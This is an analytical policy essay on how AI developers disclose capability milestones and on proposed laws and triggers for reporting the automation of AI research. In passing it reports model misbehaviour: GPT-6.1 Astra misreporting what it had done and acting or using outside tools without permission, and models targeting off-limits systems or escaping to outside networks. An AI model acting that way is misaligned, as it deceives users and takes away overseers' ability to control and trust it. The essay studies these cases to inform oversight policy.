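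OpenAI also had o3 tested by the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. An outside body had therefore checked part of the announcement and disclosed how much the higher score depended on extra computing.

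OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, 117 days after previewing it, and confirmed to ARC Prize that the released version differed from the one ARC Prize had tested. In December 2024, OpenAI had claimed that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, found that o3 solved about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*.

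The December figure may have been accurate, since the versions differed and a model usually scores higher with more computing power per problem. But anyone who took the preview as a forecast of the product would have expected too much. In the preview, OpenAI did not say how much the released model would differ, perhaps because it did not yet know.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the preview, which drew attention to a product nearly four months before it was ready to sell. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* that Altman presented the models as the start of a new phase of AI.

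### The olympiad model

In July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental OpenAI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. In the announcement, which Willison reproduced, Wei said the model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Three former medallists had graded each proof and agreed on the scores. He added that OpenAI did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for "several months".

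OpenAI chose the graders and described the result as its own evaluation. TechRepublic pointed out that until the model was available, outsiders would find it hard to verify the result as independently as Epoch AI had tested o3. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but they can't tell from the proof alone how much computing it took or how often the model failed.

The timing of OpenAI's announcement suggests that publicity mattered. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that the organisers had asked AI companies to hold their results until 28 July, but OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. If its competitors respected the request, OpenAI would have more than a week of attention to itself.

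The announcement still gave outsiders unusually direct evidence of the gap between OpenAI's public and private models. GPT-5 was about to come out, and Altman warned customers not to expect the olympiad model's abilities from it. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. But the evidence covered only mathematics, and outsiders had to guess whether the gap was as wide in hacking or AI research.

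### Mythos Preview

Anthropic planned to announce Mythos Preview, but the news leaked first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, found a draft announcement among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. The draft had headings and a publication date, so the leak probably brought the news forward by less than two weeks. Anthropic warned in the draft that the model was far ahead of others in cyber capabilities.

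Another leaked file described an invitation-only retreat where Anthropic would let the chief executives of European companies, who were potential customers, try unreleased Claude capabilities.

With its official announcement on 7 April, Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing*, which gives defenders of important software early access to Mythos Preview. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners could fix flaws before attackers found them, and Anthropic could build relationships with some of the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic could hardly have kept Mythos Preview secret while more than 50 organisations were using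 it.

Publication may also not have been entirely voluntary. Giving companies Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software seems to count as deployment under California's SB 53. If so, the law already required Anthropic to publish a report by 7 April, though probably a much shorter one.

Disclosure was more clearly voluntary during the six weeks of internal use before that date, and the public heard nothing about the model until the leak. Anthropic's policy did not require the company to say more. It commits Anthropic to publish an updated risk discussion when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. In April, the strongest model in that report was still Claude Opus 4.6, which was significantly less capable than the model staff had been using since February.

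### Astra

OpenAI gave public notice of Astra's dangers as well as its achievements before releasing the model. It told Axios first (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. Astra became available to the public 27 days after the notice.

The notice of 7 August had no test scores. OpenAI published the scores on 1 September, along with examples. In one example, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a particular file. The notice did not mention whether Astra had become better at AI research, although OpenAI's safety framework also covers AI self-improvement.

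Over the following weeks, OpenAI disclosed several unflattering facts. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had left out some training runs in which models used tools. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to admit this.

However, OpenAI published all of this within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, when it needed to show that it could control its models. Describing a model as too dangerous to release without new safeguards also advertises how capable the model is. OpenAI was more open about Astra, which was not involved in the attack, than about one of the models that was. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had never publicly named, played a key role.

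Voluntary figures can also be hard to compare. On 1 September OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had targeted off-limits systems in 56% of runs of a test based on the incident. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave Sol's figure as 48% on what appears to be the same test. Astra scored zero in both posts. The set-ups may have differed, and a required format would make such changes easier to follow.

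### Mathematical results in autumn 2026

In October 2026, the public learned about the abilities of an internal Anthropic model from a mathematical proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that the model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. A day later, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for two other basic tasks, including multiplying whole numbers, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

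If the Anthropic model was an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released on 9 November, the proof appeared about five weeks before the public could use the model. If it was a different model, the gap could be longer.

A proof is unusually strong evidence of a capability, better than the olympiad score or the o3 preview, because experts can check it line by line. But it shows only that the model succeeded once, perhaps after failing on many other problems. It is also a poor substitute for a milestone report, because readers have to work out what it implies about the model's other abilities. Anthropic gained prestige from the proof without having to publish the model's scores in hacking or AI research.

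### Missing system cards

In 2025 Google and OpenAI both failed to fully keep a promise to publish safety information about models that people were already using, which is a more basic step than announcing capabilities before release. Both had told the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public releases. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

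The commitments set no deadline, and some people cited this in the companies' defense. It could excuse Google, which published its information late, though for weeks the public did not know whether Google had tested the model or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. It cannot excuse OpenAI, which never published a report for GPT-4.1. To claim that it kept its promise, OpenAI would have to argue that the release was not "significant", a word companies were free to interpret under the commitments.

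A missing report could now be illegal under SB 53, but only for a model that a company deploys. Outsiders noticed the missing reports in 2025 because they could see the models were on sale. If a company failed to report on an internal model, outsiders might not know a report was missing.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. By the end of that month, it had decided not to release Astra's successor because of how the model behaved in alignment tests. The public learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal.

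*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

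OpenAI confirmed the decision after the Journal's report appeared, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Because the Journal published first, outsiders can't know whether OpenAI would have announced the decision later. Jain's interview was fairly candid, which suggests the company was willing to explain itself once a reporter had the story. OpenAI had also been busy with other launches. It had released Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

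A company that decides not to release a model may still let its staff use it. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models, so the company may also have restricted internal use of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had no duty to tell the public whether it did. A cancelled model also needs no system card, so its worst test results may never be published.

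A milestone rule might not have revealed this case either. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour, and the model could have been more capable than Astra without crossing any new threshold. Astra had already reached OpenAI's highest level for cyber capabilities. To reveal cases like this, a law would need a separate duty to report serious alignment failures or cancelled releases.

### What companies announce and what they don't

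| Case | Subject of the news | Who told the public first | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Test scores | OpenAI | 117 days |
| Olympiad model | Mathematics | OpenAI | "Several months", by OpenAI's estimate |
| Mythos Preview | General ability and hacking | Fortune, after a leak | No general release |
| Astra | Hacking | OpenAI, through Axios | 27 days |
| Anthropic's internal model | A mathematical proof | Two computer scientists | Unclear |
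| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions | Wall Street Journal | Release cancelled |

Companies chose to announce high scores, success in mathematics, and hacking ability. None of these announcements reported that a model had just crossed a threshold in automating AI research. The closest disclosure came six weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, when Anthropic admitted in the system card that it was less sure than before that the model had stayed below its threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic do publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but they decide when to publish and what to measure.

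Self-interest explains much of what companies choose to disclose. Announcing an olympiad medal helps a company recruit researchers and impress investors, while a notice about automated research could bring subpoenas. Companies also tended to release bad news alongside something impressive. Anthropic described worrying behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview in the same document where it called the model its most capable and best aligned. There was no product to promote alongside the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a newspaper reported them first.

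How useful the news is to outsiders also explains some of these cases. Experts can check a proof, and software companies can prepare for a new kind of attack, but most people have no such use for news about research automation. A company could therefore stay silent about it without acting in bad faith.

The August disclosures about Astra are the best evidence against a purely selfish explanation, because OpenAI volunteered facts about its delays and its incomplete monitoring. But the Hugging Face incident had already damaged its reputation, so openness may also have been its best strategy. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which a company under no outside scrutiny announced something useful to the public and harmful to itself, and such cases are inherently hard to find.

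If companies stay silent about research automation, their motive may not matter much to legislators. Whether they want to avoid embarrassment or think outsiders cannot use the news, a voluntary system will miss the milestone that advocates of disclosure care about most.

### How much a few cases can show

All five pre-release cases before the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about Google, Meta or xAI. More importantly, the table includes only milestones that somebody eventually disclosed. Nobody outside these companies knows how many others they reached and did not announce, so the five cases cannot give a rate of disclosure.

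Companies sometimes disclose capabilities before release. OpenAI published a warning about Astra within a day and still launched the model the same season. But a public promise does not guarantee a report, as the missing GPT-4.1 system card shows.

A duty that applied only to confirmed milestones would have let OpenAI wait until 1 September, so a good law would need to allow for early and uncertain warnings. But since a mandate sets a minimum, a company could still publish sooner.

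These cases also don't show how companies would behave without the threat of regulation. When OpenAI published the Astra notice, the Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed selected companies on it that week. Companies that expect legislation have a reason to show that it is unnecessary, and they might disclose less if the threat went away. Voluntary commitments can also change quickly. According to Axios, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful to control, then weakened the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead.

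California may be able to count some of the milestones that companies never made public by comparing the confidential summaries it receives under SB 53 with what the same companies told the public. The count would include only milestones that a company had connected to a catastrophic risk.

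## The case that milestone reports are not enough

Even if every developer reported every milestone honestly and on time, a company could disclose that it had automated most of its research and then carry on as before. Some critics say outsiders need to see the research itself, or at least use the models. Others want governments to limit what companies may build.

### Opening the research to everyone

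AI 2040, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes openness furthest, going well beyond the test results, safety cases and researcher access that Kokotajlo proposed in 2025. It recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier development jointly, so that neither has to rush for fear that the other will cut corners. Each government would need to see how the other side uses its computing power.

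The group compares four arrangements and guesses what share of algorithmic advances would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What outsiders would see | Advances that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, including algorithms and code | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports by US and Chinese auditors, with some redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot send information out | About 14% |
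| Shutdown of large-scale AI research | No new research to see | No estimate |

The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency. Companies would do all their training and experiments in special research data centres, where US and Chinese monitors would log the work. Model weights and some of the training data would go into a sealed database that no person could read. Code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning would go into a second database, which outsiders could query, for example by having an AI write a report on one field of research. Anyone could also buy computing time to run experiments on a partly trained model, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

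To keep the weights from leaving, each site would send out only about one megabyte of data per second. Outsiders would bid for that capacity, and a free public archive would keep a copy of everything that left. At that speed, even a thief using the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to copy one terabyte of weights.

Under this system a milestone report would be almost redundant, since outsiders could test a new model themselves. Regulators could also get advice from people outside the companies being regulated. The group also expects the system to weaken the incentive to race, which no report could do. Researchers can currently follow much of an AI's reasoning because the AI writes it out in ordinary language. A company might gain an advantage from a design that reasons in a form people cannot read. But if rivals could see and copy the design at once, the company would lose that advantage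 and would still have given up a useful safety check.

The leak estimates are very rough, and the group acknowledges that its members are not security experts. It also doesn't specify the period over which the leaks would happen. Total transparency leaks less than 100% of advances because some progress comes from better datasets, which could remain sealed. Filtered transparency still leaks nearly half of all advances, mainly because researchers remember ideas when they leave the site. By these estimates, publishing almost everything leaks 20 percentage points more than filtering it, but 53 points more than keeping researchers on site. The group mainly addresses leaks by limiting how many new algorithms companies develop, so the plan depends heavily on the agreement with China.

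The group also admits that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they could not hide the results. It expects opposition from the leading companies, because their rivals would catch up, and from much of the US executive branch.

A METR staff member who worked on the organisation's *Frontier Risk Report* explains the appeal of such access on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR could ask only questions with an obvious link to the risks it was studying, so it could not ask companies to describe their training in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the answers, and new considerations came up quickly once the companies had finished redacting and more people could join in. A milestone rule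 has a similar weakness, because a company has to report only what legislators thought to ask about.

Even so, the METR staff member calls total research transparency "a very tall order" because it would force powerful companies to give up valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system of outside audits and is hopeful about assessors who work inside the companies.

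### Letting rivals use internal models

Under a simpler proposal, called internal model transparency, a developer that starts using a model internally would also have to let researchers at rival companies use it. The developer would keep its methods secret and share only the finished model.

Letting companies use each other's models is meant to make automated research less of a competitive advantage. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. Today, Anthropic can use its coding model to build a scientific model that beats DeepMind's. If DeepMind could use the same coding model, it could combine that model with its better data and build the better scientific model. Anthropic would then have less reason to spend heavily on automating research, and every company would be tempted to let another company pay for it. Progress might slow without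 a regulator having to set a limit or judge whether any model was safe.

The proposal would also let rivals' safety teams look for faults in a model like the one involved in the Hugging Face incident. But it might create new risks, since more people would be operating a model its own developer did not yet understand.

The proposal's author calls it a rough idea and concedes that it would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. A slowdown is also harder to negotiate among many strong companies than among a few. Developers would still want good coding models because customers pay for them. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese ones could continue automating their research while the United States gave up some of its lead. Developers might also offer rivals a weakened version of a model or charge absurd prices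 for it, and the US government lacks the technical staff to check.

The duty to share a model with rivals would begin when a company started using it internally, so nobody would have to agree on when the model had automated research. But rivals could not demand access to a model they did not know existed. Someone would still have to report that internal use had begun, and a company could delay that report by describing months of useful work as testing.

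### From disclosure to binding standards

Several people who pushed for disclosure now want more than that. Kokotajlo, four other individuals and 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, signed the September letter to Senate leaders that ARI published. The signatories argue that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding standards set by the federal government. They also want Congress to let states go further. Two days before the letter, Stan reported that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws.

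Another signatory, Alex Bores, was behind New York's RAISE Act. In the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Bores joined the lawmakers behind the California and Illinois laws in calling for an independently verified agreement among companies to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. The lawmakers behind the three state laws evidently did not think reporting duties alone were enough.

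Some of the same concern comes from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development deliberately. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is more modest than asking for an immediate pause. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, so a tool for pacing has to show whether the others are slowing down too.

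Representative Whitesides responded with his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would measure research automation but not limit it. This is a sensible first step if nobody yet knows how to set a limit, though it gives the signatories only part of what they asked for.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Two bills from December 2026 would set limits. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

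Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the stronger of the two bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the resources they put into frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

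In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the aim is that safety "never depends on a company's promise". Maloy, the draft's one Republican sponsor, wants outsiders to check the companies' work and states to remain free to set their own safeguards.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. If the November forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues is right, a superhuman AI researcher would already exist by then, so the main limits would come too late to govern that milestone.

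The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. Senator Schiff had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Such monitors could matter more than the approval requirement for a model that a company keeps to itself, because the company would have no reason to apply for permission to release it.

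Representative Lori Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have stopped states from imposing new disclosure duties. The new version would not override stronger state laws and would give the government power to block dangerous models. It still sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

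### Bans and speed limits

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposal from a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment, and independent auditors in every frontier company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

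It is hard to decide where self-improvement starts. A broad definition would prohibit work that OpenAI and Anthropic already give to AI every day, while a narrow one might apply only once people had no part in the research. Any definition between the two would need a threshold, such as the share of research AI does without review, and someone would have to report when a company crossed it. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than Khanna. His bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Inspectors would need a way to recognise superintelligence before a company had built it.

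California may limit developers' resources instead. On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that a leading developer could devote to recursive self-improvement. It would also make developers wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider legislative package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

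Companies would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would check them. This would be a large change from SB 53's confidential quarterly summaries.

A cap on the share of computing power, however, does not limit the total amount. A company allowed to use 20% of its one million chips for self-improvement could double its total to two million and then use 400,000 instead of 200,000. The state could respond by lowering the cap, but only at the next quarterly review. The monthly figures could also fail to reflect a milestone. If a new model did most of a company's research on the same chips that its predecessor had used to do a third of it, the reported share would not change.

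### What the limits would need from reports

| Proposal | When the limit applies | What officials would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Before deployment, or when capabilities grow too fast | That a new model exists, and how its abilities change between tests |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | What companies' unreleased models can do |
| Khanna's ban | When AI improves itself | When AI-assisted research becomes self-improvement |
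| California's bill | When computing use exceeds the cap, or a new model is ready | Computing use, and when a company finishes a model |

A limit tied to a capability works only if someone reports that a model has reached that capability. Government evaluators working inside the company could discover this themselves, which is an advantage of the SAFE AI Act over a rule that relies on company notices. But they would still have to know which models to test and when to retest them. If CAISI allowed a company's models to gain at most ten percentage points a quarter on a set of research tasks, evaluators would need results from the same tasks every quarter, and a warning before the quarter ended if a model gained 30 points in a week.

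Supporters of binding limits also argue that a report may only record a failure if nobody has the power to act when it arrives. Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its testing in the summer. Focal News reported that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. Those admissions may help a court assign blame, but they came too late to prevent the incidents. A milestone report would come earlier than an incident report, but the company could still ignore the people who read it.

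People who have the power to act may not use it. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the committee overseeing OpenBrain could stop using Agent-4 but decides to continue. Reports to people outside such a committee could make that decision harder to defend.

A reporting duty could also start sooner than most of these limits, because companies already test their models and officials would not first have to write standards or train evaluators. Congress could require notices immediately and attach limits to them later. It could even require a short pause in internal use after a report while officials examined the model, although that would give companies another reason not to report.

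## What event should trigger a report

Before Congress could require notices, it would have to define the event that triggers one. The automation of AI research has no obvious starting point, unlike a break-in, which happens on a particular day. Staff hand over one kind of task, then another, and go on checking some of the results. Observers also disagree about whether the growing use of AI in research is evidence that full automation is coming or a mundane extension of existing software, according to *When AI Builds AI* by Toner, Beers and colleagues.

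A trigger can cause a false alarm, where a company reports a milestone it hasn't reached, or it can miss a milestone the company has reached. Triggers that give early warning tend to cause more false alarms because they rely on signs that automation is near. Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms, but the company may have used the model for months by the time it reports.

Legislators have five main kinds of trigger to choose from.

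| Trigger | Who measures it | How a company could avoid it | How fast it goes out of date | Early warning or confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the company's safety framework | The company | Rewrite the threshold or read it narrowly | Slowly, unless the company changes it | Either, depending on how the company applies it |
| Benchmark score | The company or outside testers | Test with a weak set-up | Within months | Early warning |
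| Defined role, such as superhuman coder | The company or a panel of experts | Point to one task the AI does badly | Slowly | Mostly confirmation |
| Measured speed-up of research | The company or analysts with its data | Credit the speed-up to extra computing power | Slowly | Confirmation |
| Operational measures, such as computing power used for autonomous work | The company, from its own records | Reclassify the work | As prices and working methods change | Mostly confirmation |

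### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Frontier developers have already written thresholds for research automation, so a law could simply require a report when a model crosses one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, set out the thresholds of three companies as they stood in March 2026:

- Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".
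- OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped in 2024.
- Google DeepMind has critical capability levels for machine-learning research and recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, while OpenAI's concerns the help each researcher gets. A company could give every researcher an excellent assistant without doubling the pace of progress, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. If both companies had the same model, OpenAI might have to report it months before Anthropic did. A law based on Google DeepMind's approach would also have to specify how much acceleration is significant.

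The timing of a report depends on how a company applies its threshold. Anthropic could wait until it had seen a full year of doubled progress, or it could estimate after a few weeks of internal use whether a model could cause one. For Astra's hacking skills, a duty to report would have applied in August, when OpenAI had only "preliminary evidence", if it began when a company could no longer rule out a threshold, and in September if it began with a formal decision.

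The uncertain period could last much longer for research automation. OpenAI could test Astra against real software flaws, but Anthropic had to rely partly on trends and staff impressions when it judged that Mythos Preview was below its research threshold. A company might strongly suspect for several model generations that it has crossed such a threshold without ever formally concluding that it has. "Can no longer rule out" is therefore the better wording for a milestone rule, even though some reports will turn out to be wrong.

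The larger weakness is that companies can rewrite their thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, so the March wording may not last. Companies should be free to revise their frameworks, and revisions can make them stricter. But if the reporting duty depends on the framework, a company can also postpone a report by changing the threshold. A law could prevent this by keeping the old threshold in force for reporting until a regulator accepts the new one.

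### Benchmark scores

A benchmark can give the earliest warning of the five, because a company can run it on a model that is still in training. It is also hard to dispute whether a score is above 60%. Companies and outside testers already use several benchmarks to measure research skills, including PaperBench, in which an AI tries to replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch.

Chan and colleagues explain why a high score may be a false alarm. Real research has vaguer goals than a benchmark, takes longer and requires coordination between projects. Test questions taken from public sources can leak into training data. Most current tests cover software engineering, so they are weak evidence of whether an AI can choose a promising idea. The result also depends on the set-up, including the software that lets a model use tools and keep notes. A company could use a poor set-up to keep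 its score low, or spend weeks improving the set-up to gain publicity from a high score.

Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the range on all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the two tests they recommend for disclosure, may be near their limits too. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Once every new model scores 95%, a trigger set at 60% would require a report on all of them, including models well behind the frontier.

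Two other ways of scoring would stay useful for longer. One is to report the longest task an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs to do it. Chan and colleagues put the best model at one hour and ten minutes when they wrote. This scale has no upper limit, although testers have to time people on ever longer tasks. The other is to compare AI working alone with AI working alongside a researcher. If adding the researcher no longer improves the result, the AI may be ready to do that work alone, whatever its score. The comparison is expensive because it requires skilled researchers, and their skills vary between studies.

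OpenAI has suggested a more basic measure, perplexity. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. They would use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model had reached a threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

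Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the correct next token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity would be 4, and improving to one in three would lower it to 3. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout pretraining without human graders, so it could give regulators a very early signal. But it also depends on which text the developer uses and how the model divides that text into tokens. It can also miss gains from post-training, which may make a model a much better researcher without making it better at predicting text.

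OpenAI did not specify the first threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair until someone names a number. Agreeing on a number would be easier for a report than for a limit on development, because a company that crossed the reporting threshold would only have to send a notice.

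### Defined roles

Most people would find it easier to understand that an AI can do a researcher's job than that it scored 71% on a benchmark. *AI 2027* describes one such role, the superhuman coder. OpenAI defines its automated research "intern" as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

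Someone has to decide when an AI has filled the role. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. OpenAI wanted to announce success because it had promised an intern by September. If the announcement had brought a legal duty or an inspection, OpenAI could have used the same definition to justify waiting, by arguing that few research tasks are truly "well-defined" or that an intern should succeed more often.

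Defining the trigger as a demanding role will also tend to delay the report. An AI might write most of a company's code and still fall short of the best human engineer in one specialty, so the company could truthfully deny that it had a superhuman coder. The forecasters' "automated coder" avoids this because it is defined by whether a company would rather lose its human software engineers or its coding AI. But companies are unlikely to run that experiment, and their executives could answer however they liked.

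A more precise definition would not remove the difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a researcher who told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A precise test is easier to enforce, but an AI could pass it without endangering anyone, or fail it while transforming research in a way the test does not cover.

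### A measured speed-up

A speed-up in research is the trigger closest to what advocates of disclosure worry about, because companies can make more progress in secret when research moves faster. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same performance. If the amount needed normally halves each year but one year falls to a quarter, methods are improving twice as fast.

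Showing that AI caused the change is much harder. The company may have collected better data or hired more people. Some methods also work better at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of computing power and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that level. A company that expanded its training runs could therefore report a large efficiency gain from an idea it had known about for years.

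METR's November estimate for Anthropic had a central figure of twice the historical pace, which is close to Anthropic's own threshold, but the range ran from well below the threshold to far above it. Counting only the part due to AI would lower the figure. Whether Anthropic would have had to report would therefore have depended on which figure a regulator accepted.

A measured speed-up also comes too late to serve as a warning, because an analyst needs several months of results to distinguish a lasting acceleration from one lucky discovery. A speed-up would work better as a backstop, requiring a company to explain why its research was moving so fast even if its benchmark scores and framework assessments had not triggered a report.

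### Computing power and other operational measures

Computing power is attractive to regulators because companies keep detailed records of how they use their chips. Chan and colleagues would track how much goes to training, experiments, customers and "internal inference", which means running models for the company's own work. If internal inference grows much faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research. Charnock and colleagues would ask companies what shares of internal inference go to their internal models and to other models.

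The company still decides how to classify each job. If an engineer starts an AI agent, corrects it twice and leaves it running overnight, the company could count that work as autonomous or supervised. Computing's share of the research budget can also change for reasons unrelated to how researchers use AI. If a company spends $8 billion of its $10 billion research budget on computing power and then adds $10 billion for a training run, computing rises from 80% to 90% of the budget.

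Measures of working time have the opposite problem, because a better model could make research look less automated. According to OpenAI, AI agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than its staff until June 2026, and 3.1 times as many by mid-August. A trigger set at equal working time would have fired in June, about three months before OpenAI published the comparison. But if a new model finished each task in a third of the time, the ratio would fall back to about 1 for the same amount of work.

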